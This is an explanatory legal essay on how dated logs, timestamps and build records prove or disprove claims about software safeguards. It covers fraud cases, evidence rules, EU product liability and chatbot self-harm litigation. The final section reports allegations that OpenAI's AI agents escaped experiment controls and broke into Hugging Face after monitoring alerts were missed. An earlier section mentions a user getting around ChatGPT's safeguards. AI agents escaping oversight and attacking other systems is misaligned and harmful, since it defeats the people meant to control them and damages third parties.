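Japheth Dillman and associates raised nearly $1 million for a cryptocurrency fund, Block Bits Capital, between June 2017 and August 2018. They told investors that the fund's automated trading software, the "Autotrader", was complete and working. The IRS's *Founder of cryptocurrency trading fund convicted of defrauding investors* (2026) reports that a jury convicted Dillman of wire fraud and conspiracy on 24 August 2026, after a 10-day trial. The court set sentencing for 8 December.

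Dillman's co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*. Such a witness can explain what everyone knew at the time, which log entries rarely show, but also has a reason to please the prosecution. The phrase "complete and working" also made the claim easier to disprove, because it described the software at the time of the claim and included no percentage or definition to argue about.

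### SolarWinds and its security statement

A false claim about a safeguard can be harder to disprove than one about a capability. When a capability is missing, somebody usually has to do the work instead, which leaves payroll records and invoices. A classifier that is switched off may leave no evidence except missing log entries.

SolarWinds, the company whose software updates carried a backdoor in 2020, had posted a "Security Statement" on its website describing its password rules and its *access controls*, the limits on who may use which systems. It posted the statement nearly a year before its October 2018 stock market listing, so it had no public investors at the time. The SEC sued in October 2023, alleging that the statement was false and relying largely on internal messages, audits and assessments.

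On 18 July 2024 the court dismissed most of the case. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC SolarWinds Case Mostly Dismissed by SDNY Court* (2024), the court rejected the allegations about general claims that the company prioritised cybersecurity, but let those about passwords and access controls continue. McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation* quotes the court as saying that SolarWinds "fell way short of even basic requirements". At this stage a US court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so this statement is not a finding of fact.

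In April 2025 SolarWinds asked the court to end the rest of the case without a trial, arguing that it had implemented the policies it described (summarized in Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Reach Settlement in Cybersecurity Case* (2025)). The dispute was now partly about how to read the messages. The SEC replied that if a defendant explains away his own words as "hyperbole", a jury should decide whether to believe him (quoted in MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025)).

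No jury ever decided whether SolarWinds' security statement was false. On 20 November 2025 the two sides filed the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), which ended the case for good. The SEC gave no reason beyond its own discretion and the 2024 ruling. In *Litigators of the (Past) Week*, Ross Todd (2025) interviewed SolarWinds' lawyers. One of them, Serrin Turner, said the SEC had admitted in a joint statement of facts that the company routinely implemented the controls in question. Turner is not neutral, having represented the company, and a control can be routine and still have serious exceptions. But nobody proved that the security statement was false, so it would be wrong to cite SolarWinds as a company caught lying about its safeguards.

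Dated system records might have settled the dispute much sooner, perhaps in the company's favour. If SolarWinds had exported its password settings and access lists every week and had them timestamped, both sides could have compared those records with the security statement. Instead they argued for two years, partly over what employees had meant in messages about security risks.

### A cybersecurity score that was 246 points too high

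The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. Insiders can bring a case on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the defence contractor MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle such a case over missing cybersecurity controls.

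Contractors like MORSECORP score themselves against 110 security requirements. They start with 110 points and subtract one, three or five for most unmet requirements, so the lowest possible score is −203. In January 2021 MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

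The consultant's result describes July 2022, so it doesn't prove that the score of 104 was false in January 2021. MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the required controls from 2018 to early 2023, but a score of 104 already implied that some were missing. Still, it is hard to see how an honest score could have fallen by 246 points in 18 months. There is no doubt that the score was wrong from July 2022 on, because the company had the consultant's figure but left the old one in the government's system for almost a year.

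### Did cryptographic records matter?

Cryptographic records seem to have played no part in any of these cases:

| Case | Most useful evidence | How far the case got | What a dated record could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presto | Messages and the company's later filings | SEC findings, neither admitted nor denied | The share of orders that workers entered, from the first day |
| Nate | Messages, contractors and the way orders were routed | Alleged, with a not guilty plea | The automation rate on the day of Saniger's email |
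| Block Bits | Probably the co-founder's testimony | Jury conviction | Proof of what the software could do when investors paid |
| SolarWinds | Messages, audits and assessments | Dismissed without a finding that the statement was false | The settings in force, for either side to use |
| MORSECORP | The consultant's score | Settled, with key facts admitted | The true state of the controls in January 2021 |

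Dates mattered, but they usually came from records held outside the company. Presto filed its statements with the SEC, MORSECORP entered its score in a government system, and investors had their own copies of what Nate had sent them.

Internal messages may become less useful as evidence. Turner told Ross Todd that the SolarWinds case had led lawyers to consider supervising what security staff write to one another. Turner said some supervision was advisable, but too much could discourage candour. If employees stop writing that the automation rate is "essentially zero", investigators will depend more on runtime logs and settings.

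Better records would also have protected investors earlier. Presto did not tell investors that it used off-site workers until October 2023, a year after the first of the five filings. An auditor with access to reliable order logs could have found this out in an afternoon. But Presto had no established process for checking its filings and nobody formally responsible for their accuracy, so it is not clear who would have asked for the logs.

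### Was it a plan, an average or only part of the system?

A company accused of making a false claim may reply that it was describing a plan, and that it did not necessarily lie just because the plan failed. A 1995 US law protects some forecasts from lawsuits by private investors, such as those accompanied by meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. The law does not protect statements about the present or apply to cases brought by the SEC.

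Whether a claim is about the present or the future therefore matters a great deal. Nate was trying to build AI that could shop, and Saniger could have said so truthfully. The SEC's case is that he told investors the AI was already completing purchases. If the invented company had announced in February that version 2.3 would protect all users by 3 March, an investigator would have to show that nobody there expected it to. A version control system with no recent work on the classifier might be good evidence of that, provided the dates were reliable.

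Claims stated as averages are harder to disprove, because a percentage can be correct and still mislead. In January 2023 Presto told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%. Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff and ignored the workers abroad, so the rate could be 100% even if those workers entered every order. Readers could easily take the figure to mean that no human was involved.

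The figure may have been too high even by Presto's own definition. In December 2023 the company disclosed that restaurants using its own technology averaged 85%, and that only some reached 95%. The comparison is imperfect because the two figures are 11 months apart. To check the January figure, an investigator would need the logs for that month, the list of restaurants included and the definition of an intervention, all fixed before anyone calculated the result.

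Saniger also qualified his reply to the investor, writing that his 93–97% covered "the automation piece only" and assumed users who represented the whole world. A defence lawyer could argue that he was describing the software's potential rather than that month's orders. The argument looks weak, since the investor had asked for the failure rate "today", but a jury might have to consider it.

The third reply is that the statement was true of part of the system. Presto's reported rates of 95% to 99% for "automated order completion" came from one large customer's restaurants, which used Hi Auto's technology, so they were not evidence about the units that ran on Presto's own. Hi Auto had supplied the figures for the period when Presto used only Hi Auto's technology, and Presto had not verified them independently. A release hash next to each result would have shown which system produced it.

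Whether a claim about a safeguard can be disproved often depends on how many exceptions the claim allows. One weak password disproves the claim that every password met the rules, but not the claim that the company had rules and usually enforced them. SolarWinds' defence depended on a reading closer to the second claim. To test that reading, an investigator needs to know how many accounts broke the rules, for how long, and how important those accounts were, which takes far more data than finding one weak password.

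### Why vague statements survive

The court in the SolarWinds case treated the company's more general statements as *puffery*, according to Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. Puffery is praise so general that a reasonable investor would not rely on it. Good records do not help much against it, because an investigator can know exactly what ran on every server and still be unable to call the statement false. The invented company could have described its classifier in several ways:

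| Statement | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| "We take our users' safety seriously" | Almost nothing, since the company could point to any effort at all |
| "We use advanced classifiers to protect users" | Proof that no classifier was running anywhere |
| "Our classifier checks messages for signs of self-harm" | Proof that it skipped most messages, or perhaps a whole type of message |
| "Version 2.3 checked every text message on 3 March" | One reliable record of an unchecked text message |

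This gives companies a reason to be vague. After the court dismissed the part of the case about SolarWinds' general claims, the company had to defend its specific claims about passwords for another 16 months. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics". The advice is sensible, but a cautious company might follow it by publishing no metrics.

Outsiders can counter vague claims by asking precise questions in writing. Nate told investors that its app could "transact online without human intervention", but not how often. When an investor asked about the failure rate, Saniger gave a number in a dated email that is now part of the SEC's case. A family's lawyer could likewise ask the invented company whether version 2.3 was running for this account at 14:05, what threshold it used, and whether it could act on its score or only record it.

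## Will a court admit these records and believe them?

Suppose the family sues the invented company in a US federal court. In its defence, the company offers the timestamp token from 26 February, the build provenance for version 2.3 and the log entry for 14:05. For each record, the court has to decide separately whether it is *authentic* (what the company says it is), whether it is accurate, and whether it proves the fact in dispute.

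The judge decides whether the jury may see a record, and the jury decides how much to believe it, so the jury may doubt a record that the judge admitted. An entry can come from server 17's real log and still give the wrong time because the clock was fast. Even an authentic, accurate entry may not prove that the crisis line number reached the user's phone.

### Proving that a record is authentic

The Federal Rules of Evidence set a low bar for authenticity. Under Rule 901(a), the party offering an item needs only enough supporting evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. A witness who knows the item can usually provide that evidence. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can instead authenticate the output of a "process or system" by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result".

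Since 2017, a written certificate can often replace a witness. Rule 902(13) allows this for a record that an electronic system generated, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows it for data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies, usually after comparing hashes, that the copy matches the original. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

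The company would probably need both certificates for its log, one for the accuracy of the logging system and one for the copy it brings to court.

In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a federal court in Mississippi considered data on the movements of a UPS delivery truck. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, the court held that the data were not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the process or system that produced the data. A certificate from the invented company that merely called the log "a true copy of our records" could fail for the same reason. A better certificate would explain how the server sets its clock, how the logging code determines which release is loaded, and what happens to entries when the system crashes.

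A New York court reached a similar result in October 2025, in *United States v. Gogic*. The government wanted to use spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from an encrypted phone service. A memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body that drafts changes to these rules, reports that the certificate showed only that somebody had copied the files from a storage medium. The government said it had no technical knowledge of how the police had captured or decrypted the messages. The court wanted more evidence, for example from someone who knew how the data had been produced.

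Other courts require less. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman whose mail was going missing tested an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, by posting it to her brother, and it arrived. She then posted it to her own address and tracked it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but an appeals court held that her testimony was enough under Rule 901(b)(9). By the same reasoning, an engineer might support the company's log by sending test messages at known times and showing that the right entries appeared. The committee's memorandum objects that the AirTag evidence could pass only because the standard for authenticity is so low.

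### Nineteen opinions on Rule 901(b)(9)

The Texas essay examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed Rule 901(b)(9). The evidence was admissible, or potentially so, in 12 of them. The party offering the evidence relied on the rule in only two cases, both among the 12. Thirteen opinions mentioned a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the evidence. The company would therefore be wise to offer testimony from the engineer who runs its logging system as well as a certificate.

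The essay covers only written opinions that cite the rule by number and appear on two commercial databases, and judges seldom write opinions about records they admit without argument. The 12 out of 19 is therefore not a success rate, and the sample is too small to predict much about any new kind of record.

The essay also found that courts applying the rule often confuse authenticity with accuracy. They do so because the rule asks for proof of an accurate result, although it is otherwise about whether an item is genuine. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for its repeal for this reason. One judge might therefore exclude the company's log over doubts about the server's clock, while another would admit it and let the jury weigh those doubts. The second approach seems to fit Rule 901(a) better, but the company can't count on a judge taking it.

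### Is a log entry hearsay?

*Hearsay* is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion, so courts usually do not treat data that a machine produced by itself as hearsay. In 2015, an appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had placed automatically was not hearsay, but noted that a marker a person had placed and labelled would be.

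The log contains both kinds of information. The classifier's score, the time and the release hash come from the machine, while a note reading "withdrew 2.3 at 13:50, too slow" comes from an engineer.

The company could still use such a note under Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time of the event, and the business must make and keep such records as a regular practice. The other side can have the record excluded by showing that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy. A note the engineer typed into the deployment log that afternoon would probably qualify, but a timeline the company prepared for its lawyers in June probably would not, because companies do not write those in the ordinary course of business.

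The family could offer the engineer's note against the company without having to show that it was a business record, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent uses them. Those statements normally include what employees write about their work.

Applied to the company's three records, the rules raise different problems:

| Record | Who could vouch for it | What a certificate should explain | Likely objection |
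|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp token | An employee of the time-stamping authority | How the authority keeps its clock accurate and its signing key safe | The token shows that the file existed, not that anyone used it |
| Build provenance | The engineer who runs the build platform | Which fields the platform recorded itself and which an engineer typed | The company signed a statement in its own favour |
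| Runtime log | The engineer who runs the logging system | How each entry gets its time, release hash and score | Entries may be missing, or the decision may never have reached the user |

An OpenTimestamps proof is harder to certify because no single organization runs the Bitcoin ledger. An expert would have to explain how it works and why altering an old block is impractical. The proof might be stronger than a token from a single authority but still take longer to establish at a hearing.

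If the engineer who testifies cannot explain to a jury why a matching hash matters, the company may do better with the copy of the conversation on the user's phone.

### Why proposed Rule 707 stalled

An expert witness has to pass a stricter test than Rule 901's. Under Rule 702, the judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid this test by having someone who merely ran an AI system present its output. Proposed Rule 707 is meant to prevent this.

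The committee published a first version of the rule in August 2025. It applied to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it. Of the 59 comments, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought that "machine-generated" could cover almost any digital file. The Department of Justice called the rule premature, and others wanted AI output excluded unless an expert testified about it.

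In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule but did not put the new version forward for comment. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the committee wanted technology experts to examine the draft in the autumn and help decide whether any rule was needed. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above this one agreed in June to take no action for the time being. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a symposium on the question was planned for October.

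Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. It may never take effect, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Would Rule 707 apply to the log?

The rule would not obviously apply to an ordinary log. A commenter worried about dashcam videos and "automated electronic logs", but according to the memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, these were outside the rule because they would not amount to expert testimony. The redraft is narrower and covers only "a product of artificial intelligence". The time and the release hash in the 14:05 entry are not products of AI.

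Whether the company needs an expert to support the classifier's score of 0.41 depends on why it offers the score. If the company offers it to show what the classifier did, a witness doesn't need to be an expert to report that the program returned that number. If the company offers it to show that the user was in little danger, it is using the classifier in place of a psychologist. Rule 707 would then probably apply, and the company would ordinarily need an expert to explain why the classifier was reliable. A New York court made a similar distinction in 2021, when it suggested that a party would need an expert report for an algorithm's output but not for the underlying data.

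The narrower wording leaves ordinary digital records with less scrutiny. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* points out that data from a device without AI might reach the jury through a lay witness without anyone checking that the data are accurate. It concludes that Rule 901(b)(9) should perhaps stay for now, even though it is in the wrong place.

Some of the draft would still be useful to an investigator. The accompanying note tells judges to consider which records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. One commenter, Joseph Zaki, had also asked for tamper-evident records, the model version that produced the output, and a way for outsiders to check that nothing was missing. The May note does not mention tamper-evident records or model versions. That seems a missed opportunity, because a judge would struggle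 to assess a classifier's reliability without knowing which version had run.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, summarised in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that existing exceptions would determine which ones a jury could see. According to Furman's report, the hearsay rule is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Under Bellin's approach, the company might have to show that the classifier's score, like the engineer's note, falls within the business-records exception.

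The committee is also keeping a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce some evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, rather than meet the usual lower standard. If the family had grounds to suspect that the company had used a chatbot to write the log in June, the hash timestamped at 15:00 on 3 March would be strong evidence that the log already existed by then. The draft rule would not apply if an engineer had forged the log by hand.

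### What EU law presumes about a timestamp

European law gives some timestamps a head start. Article 41 of the eIDAS Regulation, the EU's law on electronic identification and trust services, creates two presumptions for a *qualified* timestamp:

- the date and time it shows are accurate
- the data to which it is bound are intact

A qualified timestamp must come from a provider that a national authority supervises, use an accurate time source linked to UTC, and be bound to the data so that nobody could easily change the data undetected. Anyone who disputes its time or the integrity of the data has to produce evidence. A qualified timestamp from one EU country counts as qualified in all the others.

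If the company's token of 26 February were qualified, an EU court would presume that its time of 17:20:05 was correct and that the file with the matching hash had not changed since. It would not presume that the company wrote the file, that the classifier in it worked or that any server ran it.

Under Article 41, courts may not reject a timestamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or falls short of the requirements for qualified timestamps. A court can therefore consider an OpenTimestamps proof, but there is no presumption in its favor, so the party using it has to convince the court that the method is sound. A 2024 amendment added a similar presumption for qualified electronic ledgers, covering the order of their entries and the integrity of the data. This might eventually help companies that keep their release logs with a supervised provider.

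### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption is much broader than Article 41, because it can cover an ordinary business system that nobody has certified or supervised.

In criminal cases, a 1984 statute used to require a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. The older presumption that machines were working properly then applied to computers too.

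The Post Office scandal showed how much harm can result when courts trust faulty computer records. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post office branches, in cases involving shortfalls reported by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Defendants could rarely point to a specific fault, because the Post Office and Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of the software's errors.

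In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused errors in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely without the branch knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

Tamper-evident logs could have exposed Fujitsu's changes to old entries, but they could not have shown that a bug had caused a shortfall. A valid signature might even have made a jury trust the false figure more.

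In an English court, the presumption would help the invented company. The family would have to produce some evidence that the log was wrong, such as a clock fault or missing entries, and most of that evidence would be on the company's systems. The presumption is hard to defend when the party it helps also holds the evidence needed to challenge it.

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in a consultation that ran from January to April 2025. A later decision on what should replace the presumption is hard to find. The consultation covered only criminal proceedings, so a reform limited to those would not help a family bringing a civil claim.

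### Blockchain records in Chinese courts

China has more direct rules for records of this kind. In June 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, accepted blockchain evidence in a copyright case. The claimant had used an outside service to capture the infringing web page, and the service placed a hash of the capture on public blockchains. The court considered whether the service was independent and how it had captured the page, as well as the hash.

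In 2021, China's Supreme People's Court issued rules that treat the period before a record went onto a blockchain separately from the period after. If the technical check succeeds, a court may find that nobody altered the data after that point, unless there is sufficient evidence to the contrary. If the other side gives good reason to doubt that the data were true beforehand, the court must examine where they came from and how they were produced. This is a better design than a general presumption that computers work, because it treats a hash as evidence only that the data have not changed since they were recorded.

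### Has a court ruled on build provenance or remote attestation?

No published ruling on signed build provenance or remote attestation is easy to find in any country. The Texas essay describes disputes over bank records, phone data, emails, vehicle tracking and screenshots, but none over build provenance or attestation. Its search would have missed state and foreign courts and any opinion that did not cite Rule 901(b)(9). The memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reviews recent cases on AI evidence and also mentions none involving these records. It quotes a December 2025 article by Rewald and Simon on content credentials, which are signed records of where an image or other file came from and how it has changed. They write that courts have not yet adequately tested whether such cryptographic evidence meets the requirements for admissibility.

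A US court could probably admit an attestation report from server 17 under existing rules, but the company would need two kinds of witness. Someone from the chip's manufacturer, or an independent expert, would have to explain how the hardware measures and signs, and the company's own engineer would have to explain how the measurement corresponds to version 2.3 and its settings. The family's lawyer would ask both witnesses about the physical attacks researchers published in 2025, and whether anyone at the company had been alone with the server.

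## How do dates decide who is liable?

Even if a court accepts the records, it must still decide whether the company has to pay, and several of the legal rules depend on dates. A company usually wants an early date for its safeguard and a late date for its knowledge of the danger, and the same record can establish both dates.

### Defects under the EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for death, injury and some other damage caused by defective products, even if they took reasonable care. Software counts as a product, and injury includes medically recognised psychological harm.

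The directive covers products that a company first supplies in the EU after 8 December 2026. It originally applied to products supplied after 9 December, while the old law still covered those supplied before that date, so neither law covered a product first supplied on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

Member states have until 9 December to put the rules into national law. If a country is late, an injured person cannot rely directly on the directive in a claim against a private company, although the courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. A claimant therefore also needs to know when the country's own law took effect.

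The invented conversation of March 2026 took place before the new rules applied, so suppose instead that the company launches its chatbot in the EU in January 2027 and the user writes to it at 14:05 on 3 March 2027. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court judges the product's safety as of its launch or, if the manufacturer kept control after launch, as of the moment the manufacturer gave up control. The ability to send software updates counts as control.

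A chatbot that runs on the company's own servers stays under the company's control, so a court would probably judge it as it was when the user was using it, say at 14:05 on 3 March. The date version 2.3 started running for that user would then matter more than the launch date.

Under Article 7, courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which could apply to a self-harm classifier. But a product is not defective merely because a better version came out later, so the release of version 2.3 would not by itself show that version 2.2 was defective.

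A chatbot launched in 2024 would remain under the old law unless the company had substantially modified it. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it creates or increases a hazard and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. Having that assessment timestamped would help a company argue that it foresaw a change.

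### Withheld evidence and late defects

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, Article 9 requires the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also order the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a list of 100,000 hashes might not be enough. The company can ask for evidence too, such as the conversation on the user's phone.

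Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Even after full disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link, or both if the claimant shows they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

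A company that deleted the 14:05 entry after 30 days, or never logged the message, could argue that it has no evidence to disclose. The family could still rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, but would first have to show that a defect was likely.

Article 11 gives the company some defences that depend on time, and the company must prove them:

- **The defect arose later.** The company can show that the defect probably did not exist at launch. But this defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the company's control. If an engineer raised the classifier's threshold to 0.95 on 1 March, the company could not escape liability by proving that it was 0.40 in January.
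- **Nobody could have discovered the defect.** The company can rely on the limits of scientific and technical knowledge at launch or while it controlled the product. A paper published in February 2027 that showed how to find the fault might defeat this defence for a chatbot that was still under the company's control in March. Countries may also keep or introduce stricter rules that remove the defence.

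Claimants have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after launch, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A company that keeps its logs for only six months, the EU AI Act's usual minimum for high-risk systems, may be unable to prove a defence in the fourth year.

### Later repairs and lost evidence in US courts

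Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company improves its classifier after a user is harmed, and the improvement would have made that harm less likely, the user's family cannot use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to stop companies from delaying repairs for fear that a jury will see them as an admission of fault.

The family may use the improvement for another purpose, such as to contradict a witness. If the company disputes that a better classifier was feasible, the family may also use the improvement to prove that one was. The rule does not cover improvements made before the injury, even if the company made them after releasing the product.

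State courts have their own rules. California's rule covers negligence, but the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims, which can hold a company liable for a defect even if it was not careless. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was "encouraged" by OpenAI's actions after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. If such a suit includes a strict liability claim, a California court might let the jury hear about those actions.

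Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies if a party should have kept electronic information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures to repair that harm. The court may assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

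A company's duty to keep information normally begins when it should reasonably expect a lawsuit. Suppose again that the invented company's log entry from 3 March is due for deletion on 2 April. If a letter from the family's lawyer arrived on 1 April, the company should have stopped the deletion. If the letter arrived on 3 April, the company might not be liable for the loss, unless it already had another reason to expect a claim. An outside timestamp on the letter could therefore matter as much as one on the log.

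### When one day changes the result

Suppose the phone is gone, the company made no attestation report, and the two sides disagree about when the user's account moved from version 2.2 to version 2.3. The company says 15:00 on 2 March 2026, and the family says 15:00 on 3 March. The message arrived at 14:05 on 3 March, and the user came to harm at 14:40. An expert runs the message through both versions and gets a score of 0.22 from version 2.2 and 0.41 from version 2.3, where the threshold is 0.40.

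| | Version 2.3 from 15:00 on 2 March | Version 2.3 from 15:00 on 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier did | Flagged the message | Missed the message |
| What the family has to argue | The product was unsafe even though the classifier flagged the message | Version 2.2 was defective, or the company took too long to replace it |
| Effect of Rule 407 | None, because the upgrade came before the harm | The family cannot use the upgrade to prove that version 2.2 was defective |
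| What a court would judge under the EU directive, if it applied | The chatbot with version 2.3 | The chatbot with version 2.2 |

The company would be much better off with the earlier date, though it could still lose. Its timestamp from 26 February would help confirm that version 2.3 was ready by 2 March. If the family is right about the date, the same timestamp shows that a classifier able to catch this message existed five days before the user wrote it. The company could argue that building and deploying version 2.3 were a single repair covered by Rule 407. A court might well reject that argument because the company had finished the release before anyone was hurt.

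The account's deployment history would settle the date, but a record of the share of users who had version 2.3 that night would not.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides disagreed about when Tesla had the data from a crash. On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver, who was using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, had dropped his phone and reached for it.

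On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

According to the plaintiffs' evidence, the car sent a file of video and sensor data to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the file. The plaintiffs' experts found traces of the upload in the car's computer, and Tesla then located the file on its servers. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data.

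The car's computer was useful because it was outside Tesla's control. It could show that the file had reached Tesla in April 2019, but not whether anyone there opened it or knew it existed. A log of who opened the file and when would help answer that, but Tesla would hold the log. If it showed that nobody had opened the file before the plaintiffs identified it, Tesla's explanation would be more plausible.

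Rule 37(e) would not help much with evidence that has been found, because it applies only to information that nobody can restore or replace. Courts have other penalties for withholding evidence. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can tell how much the dispute over the data affected the verdict.

Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator, and argued that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The EU directive's defence about scientific knowledge would not cover that argument, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether other manufacturers had solved the problem. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla could then appeal to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, but a ruling from that court is hard to find.

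### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists claims of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, as well as wrongful death.

The amended complaint of October 2025 alleges that OpenAI weakened its instructions on self-harm in two steps. Guidelines from 2022 required the chatbot to refuse such conversations. On 8 May 2024 OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. According to the family, this version required the model to let users feel heard and point them to help, and barred it from ending or changing a conversation about self-harm. The family alleges that a new version of 12 February 2025, 58 days before Adam's death, removed suicide and self-harm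 from the list of prohibited content and required the model to take extra care instead.

The family also alleges that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, and that the share containing self-harm content rose from 1.6% to 17%. Both increases fit the claim that the February change made the chatbot more dangerous, but Adam's condition may also have been getting worse for other reasons.

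Both dated versions of the Model Spec are public, so the parties can check most of the wording without OpenAI's help. It is harder to establish when the change reached GPT-4o, the model that answered Adam. A Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI said in the February version that its live models did not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times in early 2025. The February instructions might have influenced an update before OpenAI published them, or might have affected Adam's conversations only weeks later, if at all.

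OpenAI should be able to tell from its records which version of the model Adam had on each day. With saved copies of those versions and their system prompts, an expert could run his messages through the versions from before and after the alleged change. If the later replies were no worse, the family's argument about February would be much weaker, though the earlier change from refusal to conversation would still be in dispute.

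In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that he had violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also accused the family of quoting selectively from the chats, and gave the court the fuller transcripts under seal.

Those transcripts could help reconcile OpenAI's figure with the 377 flagged messages alleged in the complaint. If exactly 100 referrals had each followed a different flagged message, about 27% of the flags would have led to a referral. But some referrals may have followed messages the system did not flag, or come days too late. An expert would have to match the referrals to the flags by message and time.

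The terms of use would help OpenAI less under the European Union directive, which does not let a contract reduce a company's liability to an injured person. A court could still reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued two OpenAI entities over the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experiments, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. These allegations have not been tested at trial.

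One contested date is when OpenAI learned of the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports, citing OpenAI's technical report, that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June but the tests continued.

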